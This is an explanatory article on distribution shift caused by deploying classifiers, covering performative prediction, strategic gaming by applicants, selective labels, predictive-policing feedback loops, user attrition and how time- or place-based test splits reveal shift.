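# Distribution shift when a population responds to the classifier deployed on it

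## What it means to treat a population as a fixed distribution

Supervised learning uses past cases with known outcomes to derive a rule for predicting unknown ones. A bank, for example, has records of borrowers and whether they repaid, and a hospital has records of discharged patients and whether they came back. The recorded facts about a person are the features, X, and the fact to predict is the outcome, Y. A classifier is a function f that takes the features and returns a prediction, f(X). An organisation that deploys a classifier uses its predictions to make decisions about new people, and the predictions are good only to the extent that these people resemble those in the records. Statisticians call a change in the population that reduces this resemblance distribution shift. Some shift would happen without the classifier, as the economy changes or a town's population ages, but some happens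 because people respond to the decisions the classifier leads to, which changes the population that the records came from.

### A population as a table of weighted rows

To make resemblance exact, statisticians represent a population as a probability distribution. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* describes such a distribution as a static table. Each column is a measured attribute, and each row is one combination of values, weighted by the share of the population that has it. The practice goes back at least to 1693, when Edmond Halley tabulated births and deaths in a small town to estimate life expectancy, which helped investors price annuities. It remained scientifically and politically contentious for centuries, and only the success of statistics in the 20th century made it seem obvious.

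A hypothetical lender charges every borrower the same interest rate and records one feature of each, whether they use much or little of their available credit.

| Use of available credit | Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Repays | 0.776 |
| Light | Defaults | 0.024 |
| Heavy | Repays | 0.164 |
| Heavy | Defaults | 0.036 |

This table gives the lender's population distribution, which is the probability of each combination of features and outcome in the group on which the lender will use a classifier. We can calculate other rates by adding up rows. For example, 6% of borrowers default and 20% are heavy users of credit. Among heavy users, 18% default (0.036 out of 0.2), compared with 3% of light users.

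Suppose the classifier flags heavy users as future defaulters. Judging how good it is requires a loss, which assigns a number to each pairing of guess and outcome according to how bad it is. The classifier's risk is its average loss over the table, with each row counted by its weight. If every mistake has a loss of 1 and every correct guess a loss of 0, risk is the error rate. Here it is 18.8%, because the classifier misses the 2.4% who default on light use and wrongly flags the 16.4% who repay despite heavy use. A classifier that flags nobody has an error rate of only 6% but is useless. It scores better because this loss counts both mistakes equally. If a missed default instead has a loss of 10 and a wrong flag a loss of 1, flagging nobody has a risk of 0.6, while flagging the heavy users has a risk of 0.404, the lowest possible. In general, the best classifier flags a group when its chance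 of default exceeds a threshold set by the losses. The threshold is one half when both mistakes have the same loss and one eleventh when a missed default has ten times the loss of a wrong flag.

A lender sees only a sample from the table, and supervised learning assumes that the cases in it are independent draws from the same distribution. To make a draw, we pick a row at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and record it. "The same distribution" means that the weights are identical at every draw, whether the case is used in training, used in testing or classified after deployment. "Independent" means that the result of one draw doesn't change the probabilities at the next, so one borrower's default is no evidence about the next borrower.

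### What the table leaves out

Treating a population as a fixed distribution means assuming that it is immutable, like a table one can sample from forever without changing it. As Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan put it, "Nothing we do can change the population." They call the difference from human populations stark, because those change over time, sometimes rapidly, through what individuals do and how they interact.

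If a population only changes over time, the lender can still describe it with a separate distribution for each period. The cases the lender learned from come from one year's distribution and the new cases come from another's, so the two sets no longer share the same distribution. But each distribution may still be a fair description of the population in its own period, and a lender with fresh records can estimate a new one.

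Change caused by interaction is harder to correct for. When a factory closes and forty of its workers default together, their cases are not independent draws, however recent the table is. When people react to one another or to the lender, their behavior depends on things the table doesn't record, such as the terms of the loan or the advice circulating about how to get one. A newer table may not fix this, because acting on it may make it outdated.

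Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan name another assumption, which is easy to miss because nobody states it. Since the table gives a fixed weight to each pair of features and outcome, nothing anyone does on the basis of X, including making a prediction, can influence Y. Their counterexample is a school that predicts which students are likely to drop out and then helps them, making them less likely to do so. The students need not react to the prediction, or even know of it, because the school's action is enough. The assumption is safer where the outcome has already happened. Labelling last month's transaction as fraudulent cannot change whether it was fraud, though it may well change what fraudsters try next month.

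None of this requires the more radical view that the data come from no true distribution. Even if the table was accurate when someone drew it up, one can still ask how long it stays accurate and how using it affects its accuracy.

### Why the assumption is worth making

The assumption persists because it lets people reliably estimate a classifier's error rate from a sample. Suppose the lender fixes its classifier and then tests it on n fresh, independent cases. By Hoeffding's 1963 inequality for averages of bounded random quantities, the probability that the test error rate differs from the population error rate by t or more is at most 2exp(−2nt²). Setting this bound to 5% with n = 10,000 gives t ≈ 0.0136, so 10,000 cases are enough to estimate the error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points with 95% confidence.

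The lender needs to know very little to use the inequality, which holds for any population distribution, any number of features and any classifier, including one whose workings nobody understands. The size of the population does not matter either. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives roughly 15,000 as the number of cases needed for a margin of one point. That figure comes from a one-sided form of the inequality, which guards against error in only one direction. Guarding against error in both directions takes about 18,400 cases. In both forms, halving the margin takes four times as many cases, so the lender can calculate in advance how many it needs.

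A research practice depends on treating the population as a fixed distribution. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems describes machine learning as relying on a single trick: split the data, allow anything on the training part, and rank the models on the test part. Such a test requires only cases that represent the population, without any theory of borrowers or lending.

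The guarantee depends on that last condition. A test of the flagging rule on 10,000 of the lender's borrowers will very probably give an error rate within 1.4 points of 18.8%, which is the rule's error rate in the population those borrowers came from. Testing more borrowers from that population narrows the margin around 18.8%, but it doesn't show what the error rate would be in a population with different weights.

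In some uses, the weights stay fixed for long enough, or change for reasons that don't involve the classifier. Fybish and Susnjak (2026) note in their review of the field, *When Predictions Shape Reality*, that feedback from a model to its own data is less common in weather prediction than in product recommendation or medical diagnosis. The assumption is best judged separately for each use, which requires specifying exactly what has changed when it fails.

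### Which part of the table has changed

The joint probability of features and outcome can be written as p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x), where p(x) is how common the features are and p(y|x) is the chance of the outcome given those features. It can also be written as p(y) p(x|y). A classifier's risk is an average over both factors, so a change in either can change the risk even if the classifier stays the same. Cosma Shalizi's Carnegie Mellon University lecture notes on data mining group the cases by which factor changes.

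In covariate shift, the distribution of features changes but the chance of the outcome given the features stays the same. Suppose the lender opens branches in a poorer district, and heavy users of credit go from 20% to 40% of borrowers, while heavy users still default at 18% and light users at 3%. The flagging rule now makes mistakes on 34.6% of borrowers, far outside the margin around 18.8% that the test established. It is still the best rule under the ten-to-one losses, because it uses the true chance of default in each group and neither chance has crossed the threshold. Most real models only approximate these chances, and according to the Carnegie Mellon University notes, the best approximation depends on where the data lie. For example, the straight line that best fits one part of a curve fits another part badly.

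In label shift, the frequency of the outcomes changes but the distribution of features given the outcome stays the same. Disease is a natural example because the illness causes the symptoms. Suppose 80% of people with influenza have a fever, as do 10% of people without it. If 5% of a clinic's patients have influenza, a patient with a fever has a 30% chance of having it. If an epidemic raises that share to 20%, the chance rises to 67%, even though the fever rates with and without influenza are unchanged. A clinic that diagnoses whatever is more likely than not should now diagnose feverish patients with influenza.

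In concept shift, the chance of the outcome given the features changes. The standard example is Google Flu Trends, which estimated the prevalence of influenza from people's Google searches. It worked for a time, then failed because the relation between searching for certain words and having influenza had changed.

These definitions overlap. The epidemic also changed the chance of influenza given a fever, so in the broad sense it was a concept shift as well. The Carnegie Mellon University notes separate the two by requiring that either the distribution of features or the frequency of the outcomes stay the same in concept drift (their name for concept shift). The distinction matters in practice because someone who knows that only the frequency of the outcomes changed has much less to relearn.

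### When the classifier causes the change

A shift in any of the factors can be exogenous or performative. An exogenous shift would have happened whatever classifier the organisation had deployed. A performative shift, or "the response" for short, results from deploying the classifier. In Fybish and Susnjak's clinical examples, an ageing population is an exogenous shift. A system that sorts patients by urgency may change who comes to the hospital and when, while the same symptoms still indicate the same conditions. This is a performative covariate shift. A model that predicts readmission may prompt extra care that keeps patients at home, so that patients with the same recorded features return less often than before. This is a performative concept shift.

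Economists encountered this problem long before machine learning existed. Morgenstern (1928) argued in *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("Economic Forecasting") that economic theory and statistics could not produce a valid forecast of the economy. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, his reason was that when an authoritative forecast reaches many people, it causes economic activity that changes the outcome being forecast. He thought this problem affected predictions about society in general, but not forecasts of natural events. Practitioners at the time had the same worry. Dominquez, in *Forecasting the Depression*, retells a story about the Harvard Economic Service, which issued monthly reports on the economy. In the summer of 1929, a statistical assistant there noticed that the charts indicated a sharp downturn. The Harvard professor W. L. Crum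 saw no cause for one in current business, and he also feared that a pessimistic forecast from such an influential service could itself do harm.

Morgenstern's conclusion was too strong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and Herbert Simon independently, argued that a published forecast can in principle still come true if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. A forecaster who accounts for the effect of publication may therefore still be right, although Morgenstern's objection holds against one who ignores it.

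Statistics and machine learning took up neither the objection nor the reply, and went on treating the population as indifferent to any model's predictions. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, date the change to 2020 and to one paper, which Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, revised the following year. Its main device is the distribution map. Write θ for the adjustable numbers that specify a model. The distribution map is a function D that gives, for each θ, the distribution D(θ) of features and outcomes that arises once someone makes decisions with that model. The performative risk of a model is then its average loss on the distribution that its own deployment produces:

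PR(θ) = average of loss(z; θ) over cases z = (x, y) drawn from D(θ).

Performative risk depends on θ through both the loss and the distribution D(θ), whereas ordinary risk depends on it only through the loss. Choosing a different model therefore changes both the predictions and the people they are about. If D(θ) is the same for every θ, performative risk reduces to ordinary risk, so the fixed table is a special case of this framework. In practice, the lender does not know D. Its records come from the distribution that its past decisions produced, and it generally cannot tell from them what distribution another model would produce.

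The framework keeps a fixed element of its own. Deploying the same model twice, years apart, must yield the same distribution both times, so the assumption of constancy has moved up a level, from the distribution to the map. Perdomo and colleagues accept this knowingly, as a way round the trouble that earlier work had in finding a common language for shifts of every origin. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, relax it, on the ground that real shifts are rarely of one kind only. In their model the distribution at time t is

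D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) D(θ) + α_t P_t,

where P_t is a distribution that drifts for outside reasons and α_t, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of the drifting part. With α_t at 0 all that remains is the response; with α_t at 1 the classifier has no influence at all. The formula is still a simplification, since outside events can change how much the response counts but not the form that it takes.

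The invented lender shows the response in its barest form. Perdomo and colleagues describe a bank that judges an applicant likely to default, charges a high interest rate on that account, and so makes default likelier. Let the lender likewise give up its flat interest rate, forecast the share θ of its borrowers who will default, and price its loans to cover that share. Dearer loans are harder to repay. Suppose that the default rate that follows is

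R(θ) = 0.06 + 0.4θ,

so that each percentage point in the forecast, through the price, adds 0.4 points to the defaults. D(θ) is then a population in which a share R(θ) defaults. Under the flat rate 6% of borrowers defaulted, and the lender duly forecasts 6%. Against its records the forecast is exactly right. But R(0.06) = 0.06 + 0.024 = 0.084, and 8.4% of the borrowers who pay the new prices default. If the lender refits its model to the new figure, it changes its prices, and hence the default rate, once more. Nor can it tell from the 8.4% alone whether its own pricing raised the rate or the economy had a bad year.

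## The ways a deployed classifier changes its population

The lender's default rate rose from 6% to 8.4% through a chain of events, from forecast to price to default, that its staff could have traced in advance. To find such a chain, a deployer can take a single case and follow the prediction from the screen where it appears to the next dataset, asking four questions on the way:

1. What does anyone do because of the prediction, and can that action change the outcome?
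2. Who knows or can guess what the classifier rewards, and which of their features can they change?
3. Whose outcomes reach the records, and does the decision determine this?
4. Who comes back, or applies at all, after seeing how the classifier treats people like them?

At each point, the deployer notes whether p(x) or p(y|x) changes. Sometimes neither changes, and the only difference is which cases the deployer observes.

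Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, used dynamical systems theory to build a similar scheme and found that it covered the examples in 24 papers on the subject. They distinguish a population's response from a feedback loop. A higher interest rate can cause defaults whether or not anyone retrains the model, but this becomes a loop only when the defaults enter the training or test data.

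### Acting on the prediction changes the outcome

A prediction is self-fulfilling if the action it prompts makes the predicted outcome more likely, and self-defeating if the action makes it less likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give an example of each. A video service that predicts a visitor will like a video displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A traffic service that predicts a road will be empty sends drivers there, and they fill it.

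Hospital predictions can be self-defeating or self-fulfilling, depending on how staff respond to them. The readmission model is self-defeating when the extra care succeeds, but a model that predicts death can be self-fulfilling. In an example from Fybish and Susnjak, a high predicted chance of death leads doctors to replace life-saving treatment with supportive care, and the patient dies. Suppose the model gave that patient a 90% chance of dying when the true figure with treatment was 60%. The death would still be counted as a correct prediction. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) discusses this danger, which can be present even when a model's measured accuracy is good.

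What moves here is p(y|x), and writing the action a into the formula makes clear why:

p(y|x) = sum over actions a of p(a|x) p(y|x, a).

Deploying a classifier changes p(a|x), the chance that a person with features x receives each action, but may leave the effect of the action itself, p(y|x, a), unchanged. Suppose heavy users of credit default at 18% under the lender's flat rate and would default at 24% under a higher one. Once the lender charges all heavy users the higher rate, their default rate rises to 24%, even though the way people respond to each rate hasn't changed.

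Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that a bank could therefore predict default at a given interest rate instead of default in general. This is sound advice for a bank that has charged similar people different rates. A lender that has charged only one rate has no records of heavy users at the other rate, so it cannot estimate the 24% from its past data, however much it has.

Decisions based on a classifier's output can change people's features too, even when nobody is trying to influence the classifier. Pagan and colleagues point out that a loan raises the borrower's credit score if the borrower repays it and lowers the score if the borrower defaults. On a content platform, the time someone spends on an item is a feature for the next recommendation, but it depends on what the platform displayed, even if the person's interests never change.

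### People change their features to get a better decision

People who know which features a classifier rewards have a reason to acquire them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children do better at school when their parents own many books. If a school used the number of books to decide admissions, some parents would soon acquire books they never read to get their children in.

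They model this as a game in two moves. The deployer publishes a classifier f, which gives +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. A person with features x then picks new features x′, at a cost c(x, x′), so as to maximise

f(x′) − c(x, x′).

Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection on this scale, so rejected people change their features only if they can get accepted at a cost below 2. People who are already accepted don't change, and neither do those too far below the decision boundary for the change to be worthwhile. The rest change just enough to cross the boundary, so they cluster right above it.

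Suppose 100 applicants score just above the lender's cut-off and repay at 90%, while another 100 score just below it and would repay at 70%. The rejected applicants learn that they can pass the cut-off by paying down a credit card in the week before they apply. If all of them do so without becoming more creditworthy, the upper band contains 200 people, of whom 90 + 70 = 160 repay, and its repayment rate falls to 80%. If only half of them do so, 125 out of 150 repay, or 83%. In both cases, a lender that needs 85% to break even now loses money on this band.

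In this example, no one's chance of repaying has changed, so Hardt and colleagues judge a classifier by whether it gives the right answer for a person's original features. But the lender sees only the altered features, and the chance of repayment among people with those features has fallen from 90% to 80%. For the lender, both p(x) and p(y|x) have changed.

Spammers, fraudsters and malware authors respond to filters in the same way, but they have no interest in being classified correctly. The share of spam may stay the same while the features of spam change and those of legitimate mail do not. Senders change the features that are easy to change and keep those their scheme depends on, so the easily changed features are the first to stop being useful to the filter. In an experiment on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, Hardt and colleagues set the modeled cost of changing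 each feature to reflect this difference. Removing a link to malware, for instance, has a high cost because the message is useless to the spammer without it.

Strategic behavior can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy, at least in simulation. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) reproduced the experimental setting of Hardt and colleagues and tested a model trained without regard to strategic behavior. The model's accuracy was 81% when people's features stayed fixed and about 54% when people could change them, on data where guessing would score 50%. The simulated people followed the best-response rule exactly, whereas real applicants know less about the classifier and use what they know less effectively.

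### Gaming and improvement

Some people respond to a classifier by acquiring the quality it is meant to predict, instead of gaming it as an applicant does by paying down a card for a week. If the 100 applicants below the cut-off become as reliable as those above it, 180 of the 200 repay, the rate in the upper band stays at 90%, and the lender gains 100 good customers. The shift in p(x) is the same as in the gaming case, but p(y|x) has not moved, so this is a performative covariate shift. The lender can't tell the two cases apart by counting applicants and has to wait for the repayments.

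Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define improvement as the average outcome after people have responded to a classifier minus the average outcome before. A classifier encourages improvement if this difference is positive, and gaming otherwise. Their example is a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better programmers, applicants who contribute more in order to get hired will improve. If skill leads people to contribute but contributing teaches them nothing, the extra contributions won't make applicants more skilled. Both explanations fit the same correlation in the company's records, so the company needs causal knowledge to tell whether its classifier will encourage improvement. Miller and colleagues prove that designing classifiers that encourage improvement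 is at least as hard as discovering which variables cause which.

A classifier that uses only a symptom of the outcome can still lead people to improve the outcome itself, so a deployer can't choose features just by excluding symptoms. Miller and colleagues describe a case in which X causes the outcome Y, Y causes Z, and the classifier uses only Z. If raising X and Z together is easier than raising Z alone, people raise both, and Y rises along with X. For example, an exam mark doesn't itself teach anyone anything, but an exam encourages studying when that is the easiest way to get a good mark, and gaming when cheating is easier.

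*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) argues that the choice of rule therefore affects which kind of effort people make. The difficulty of each kind matters too. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) analyses a choice between reliable improvement and manipulation, which is easier but may fail. In every equilibrium of the model, the people closest to the threshold choose manipulation. People further away choose improvement if it is easy enough, but if it is very hard, everyone who acts manipulates. This result is theoretical, but it gives the lender a reason to distrust applicants who have just cleared the threshold more than those who have come a long way.

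Sometimes the deployer tells people how to get a different decision. A bank might inform a rejected applicant that saving 10% of income instead of 8% would have been enough. Computer scientists call such advice algorithmic recourse and have mostly studied it one applicant at a time. *Endogenous Macrodynamics in Algorithmic Recourse* (Altmeyer, Dobiczek and colleagues, 2023) simulates what happens when many people follow the advice and the deployer then retrains. The decision boundary moved towards the rejected side, so the next applicants needed to change less to be accepted. In the paper's lending illustration, the bank gains borrowers but they are less creditworthy on average. Retraining can also change the decisions on people who received no advice.

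### The decision determines which outcomes the deployer sees

A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Similarly, an employer learns how well its recruits work but not how well the rejected candidates would have. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that, because of this problem, the data for judging a new system come from the decisions of the system it is supposed to improve on.

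A deployed classifier can make a lender's records unrepresentative even if the population doesn't change. If the hypothetical lender stops lending to heavy users of credit, its new records contain only light users, 3% of whom default, while the default rate in the population under the old terms would still be 6%. If the decision depends only on recorded features, the records are still correct for light users but contain no new data on heavy users. The problem is worse if staff make exceptions for heavy users who impress them in an interview. If, say, 10% of those borrowers default, the records show a 10% default rate for heavy users, although 18% of all heavy users would default, and nothing in the records reveals the discrepancy.

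Predictive policing systems use records of past incidents to decide where to send patrols, and the patrols then record further incidents. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn. One officer covers two areas, A and B, and the urn contains a ball for each recorded incident, coloured by area. Every morning the officer draws a ball, goes to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour.

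The assumptions are favorable to the police. The officer discovers crime at the true rate in each area, so prejudice does not affect what the officer notices. The records contain only a count of incidents, and at first all incidents come from patrols. The crime rates never change. The aim is to allocate patrols in proportion to each area's share of the crime.

If the two areas have equal crime rates, patrols should settle at an even split. Instead, they settle at a proportion that depends on chance and on the balls in the urn at the start, and continued patrolling does not correct this. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely.

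If the rates differ, even slightly, the result is more extreme. Let the officer have a 10% chance of finding a crime on a visit to A and an 11% chance in B, and let s be the share of patrols that go to A. A's expected share of new records is

0.10s / (0.10s + 0.11(1 − s)).

When the patrols are equal, A's share of new records is 47.6%, which is exactly its share of the crime. Once the patrols follow the records, A's share of patrols, s, falls to 47.6% and its share of new records drops to 45.2%, because A's lower crime rate now reduces both how often the officer visits and how many crimes each visit finds. A's share keeps falling, and Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run B gets all the patrols.

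Crimes that residents report themselves reach the records wherever the officer is, so they weaken this effect, though they don't remove it. Suppose the crime rates are 10% in area A and 30% in area B, and that reported and discovered incidents count equally. Area A has a quarter of the crime but ends up with about 18% of the patrols, according to the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive.

One way to correct predictive policing software is to discard some of the incidents that patrols discover. If 90% of patrols go to area A and 10% to area B, the police drop each incident discovered in A with probability 90% and each one in B with probability 10%. More generally, if a share s of patrols goes to A, and the crime rates are 0.10 in A and 0.11 in B, the expected number of incidents kept is proportional to s × 0.10 × (1 − s) for A and (1 − s) × 0.11 × s for B. The patrol shares cancel, leaving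 the ratio of the crime rates. Survey statisticians do the same by weighting each response by the inverse of the chance of collecting it. The correction changes only the inputs, so the police can apply it to software whose workings they can't see. It requires patrols in both areas, since an area that nobody visits has no discovered incidents to adjust.

Ensign and colleagues tested this in simulation with data from Oakland, California. Police records listed 609 past incidents in the area with the most and 7 in another chosen at random. Estimates of drug use suggested a much smaller difference, of 3.69 incidents a day against 2.36, which would justify sending 61% of patrols to the first area. Using only discovered incidents, the urn model eventually sent every patrol to the first area. They also ran PredPol, a predictive policing program that Los Angeles and other cities had used, through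 300 simulated years. Its predictions varied widely between runs and did not settle at the right share, but with the correction they fluctuated around it.

These results come from simulations that still assume officers and residents record crime at its true rate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that reporting actually varies by area and by type of crime. Without the assumption, the runaway effect would still occur, but the correction might not work.

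### People whom the classifier serves badly leave

A classifier can change its population by causing people to leave, so that the next dataset comes from those who stayed. A rejected candidate may not apply again, and customers may stop using a voice assistant that keeps getting their speech wrong. If non-native speakers give up on a speech recogniser, its developers have fewer recordings of them to train on, and the next version works even less well for them.

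Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe the size of each group by

users next round = users now × share who stay + newcomers,

where the share who stay falls as the group's risk rises. In the simplest version, people leave in proportion to the errors they experience. A group with 1,000 newcomers a round and an error rate of 10% then settles at 10,000 users, whereas at an error rate of 20% it settles at 5,000. Doubling a group's error rate halves its size.

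Retraining can turn a small chance difference between groups into a large one. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups of the same size for which one classifier initially worked about equally well. By chance, one group lost a few more users than the other. Retraining to minimise the average error then favoured the larger group, so more users left the smaller one. After 500 rounds, the smaller group contributed hardly any data.

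Hashimoto and colleagues recruited 1,000 online workers to copy out tweets with an autocomplete program and asked whether they would keep using it. Some tweets were in African-American English and others in standard American English. In a simulation based on the answers, about 70% of those copying the African-American English tweets kept using the program when it was trained in the ordinary way. Training that gave more weight to large errors raised this to 85%. The conditions were somewhat artificial, since the workers only stated their intentions and many may not have written in the dialect they were copying.

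Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) study such drift in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*. They consider a service that starts with almost no users and treats a group better as its share grows, at the expense of the other group. Under these conditions, once a group's share begins to fall, it keeps falling. A deployer who wants to stop the decline has to know why people leave. Users of a speech recogniser leave because of errors, but loan applicants leave because of rejections, including correct ones. Zhang and colleagues find that equalising the wrong quantity between groups can let the disparity grow.

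A classifier can also serve a minority poorly when nobody leaves. Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe (2022), in *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, generated data with a majority of 80% and a minority of 20% who changed their features strategically but never left. After 30 rounds of retraining, the model was correct about 89% of the time for the majority and 54% for the minority. Departures from the minority would make this worse by further reducing its weight in the average.

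When badly served users leave, a model's overall error rate can fall even though the model hasn't improved for anyone. Suppose 900 users experience an error rate of 5% and 100 experience 40%, for an overall rate of 8.5%. If half of the second group leaves, the overall rate falls to 6.8%.

### Several responses at once

A single lender can face all of these effects at once. Its prices cause defaults, its applicants tidy up their accounts, it never sees how the people it rejected would have repaid, and some of them stop applying. The effects may also cancel out. Higher prices raise the default rate, but it falls when the riskiest borrowers leave. A steady default rate is therefore poor evidence that the population has stayed the same, and looking for signs of each effect separately is more informative.

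| Route | What moves | Direction of the loop | Sign in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action on the prediction changes the outcome | p(y\|x) | Self-fulfilling if the action makes the predicted outcome likelier, self-defeating if it prevents it | After deployment, outcomes change for the people who receive the action but not for similar people who don't |
| People change their features | p(x); with gaming, p(y\|x) as well | Gaming undermines the rule; improvement can leave it as accurate as before | Cases collect just above the cut-off; their outcomes get worse with gaming and hold up with improvement |
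| The decision determines which outcomes the deployer sees | The selection of cases in the records; the population may stay the same | Self-reinforcing, since the records support the decisions that produced them | Outcomes are missing for whole groups, or the number of records follows the deployer's own activity |
| Badly served people leave | p(x), through the mix of groups; p(y\|x) too if the features don't identify the groups | Self-reinforcing, since a smaller group counts for less in training | A group's share of users falls while the overall error rate holds steady or improves |

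## What tests before deployment can and cannot show

Before the lender replaces its old rule with a new one, it can test the new rule on borrowers whose outcomes it already knows. It keeps these borrowers out of training and measures the rule's error rate on them. The test can't detect any distribution shift if the held-out cases differ from the training cases only by chance, but if they come from a later year, it can detect whatever changed in between. Tests get stronger as the held-out cases come closer to the conditions in which the lender will use the rule.

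### Splitting the records at random

The weakest and most common test is a random split, in which the lender shuffles its records, trains on most of them and tests on the rest. In ten-fold cross-validation, a more thorough version, the lender divides the records into ten parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other nine. Testing on held-out records catches a model that has memorised its training cases and learned little that applies to others. It also estimates the error rate in the population the records came from, within the margin given by Hoeffding's inequality.

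A random split can't reveal any shift, because shuffling gives both parts the same distribution. Suppose the default rate among light users of credit doubled in the final year of the records. The training and test cases would include that year in equal proportion, so the test error would average over old and new conditions, but the lender needs to know the error under the new ones. Shuffling also lets a model train on cases more recent than the test cases, an advantage it will never have in use.

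### Splitting by time

A split by time removes this advantage, since the lender trains on older cases and tests on newer ones. The choice of split matters a great deal for malware detectors. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, and a random split usually puts at least one member of every family into the training data. The detector is then tested only on relatives of programs it has already seen, whereas in real use new families keep appearing.

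In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) measured the difference on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware, in line with estimates for Android apps in general. They tested two published detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, first with ten-fold cross-validation and then by training on apps from 2014 and testing on apps from the next two years. They scored the detectors by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged apps that are malware) with recall (the share of malware that the detector flags). A perfect detector scores 1.

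| Test | Malware in training and test data | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 10% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Train on 2014, test on 2015–16 | 10% | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Train on 2014, test on 2015–16 | 90% | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The last row shows that ordering the cases by date isn't enough. When 90% of the apps are malware, a program that flags every app has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 score of 0.95. MaMaDroid's score of 0.96 is only 0.01 higher. A time split therefore also needs a realistic share of malware in the test period. Pendlebury and colleagues add that the malware and the legitimate apps must come from the same months. Otherwise, a detector can score well by telling old apps from new ones, for instance by whether they use functions that Android introduced only recently.

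The time split also changed which detector looked best. MaMaDroid had the highest published score, up to 0.99, in a test where most apps were malware. In cross-validation with a realistic share of malware, DREBIN and a third detector, based on deep learning, did equally well. In the time split, the deep-learning detector had the highest average over the 24 months, 0.64, although DREBIN did better for the first few months. The right choice therefore depends on how long the deployer plans to go without retraining. The extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) found that even retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time.

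A time split measures the total shift between two periods without separating its causes. Some of the new malware in 2015 was probably written to evade the detectors then in use, so the test may well include a response to those detectors. It can't include a response to the detector under test, because nobody had yet written malware to evade it. Similarly, if the lender introduced its current rule halfway through its records, the later cases include the response to that rule but not to its replacement.

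Delayed outcomes limit the test further. *Learning Under Random Distributional Shifts* (Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler, 2024) studies predictions of how asylum seekers will fare in different parts of the Netherlands. Officials can use these predictions to decide where to place them. In the paper's set-up, the outcome takes two periods to observe, so the most recent people with complete outcomes arrived two periods ago. A time split on complete records can't cover any change since then.

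A past shift also may not continue. Bansak and colleagues model social and economic change as a series of random shocks in which one period's shock doesn't predict the direction of the next. If this is right, a time split may suggest how large the next shift will be but not its direction. They also mention that the old conditions could return after a pandemic year. A model that failed a test on data from that year might have worked well the next year.

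### Splitting by place or group

Instead of a time period, the deployer can hold out an entire hospital, state or group of customers. Miller (2022), in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, cites systems for detecting pneumonia and sepsis that failed dramatically when trained at one hospital and used at another. Testing on a random split of the pooled records would not have revealed this, because every hospital in the test set would also have contributed training cases.

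WILDS, one of the standard collections of such tests, contains ten real-world datasets, including satellite images and microscope images of tissue. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), WILDS showed that methods that excel on artificial shifts still leave substantial performance gaps on natural ones. Miller's study included WILDS and covered more than 100,000 models and 60 natural and synthetic shifts in images and text. Small changes in the data typically caused large drops in accuracy, and the drops were similar across models. Models with different architectures, larger training sets or techniques meant to make them robust mostly followed the same pattern. Miller concluded that better algorithms alone were unlikely to solve the problem.

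For predictions about people, Miller and his co-workers built datasets from the US census that cover every state and several years, so a researcher can hold out states or years to test for different kinds of shift. A model that fails in a held-out state may depend on something local, such as how that state's residents earn their living. But comparing states within a single year won't reveal the effect of a recession that reaches all of them that year. Nor will it reveal how people respond to a rule that a lender already applies everywhere, because that response is present in both the training and test cases.

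### Collecting a new test set

All of these splits reuse old records. Collecting new cases is a more demanding test. The best-known example involves ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that researchers used throughout the 2010s to compare image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the process that had produced its test images. They took 10,000 new photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from around the same dates, and gave online workers the original labelling instructions. The models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images. The model that was most accurate on the old images fell from 83% to 72%.

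Recht and colleagues consider three possible causes of the drop in accuracy. The first is chance, but with 10,000 images the margin of error is only about one point. The second is overfitting to the old test images, which researchers had used for years to choose between models. If that were the cause, recent models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones, but each extra point of accuracy on the old images came with about 1.1 extra points on the new ones. This doesn't exclude overfitting that affects all models equally, but it makes the third cause, a difference between the two distributions, the most likely.

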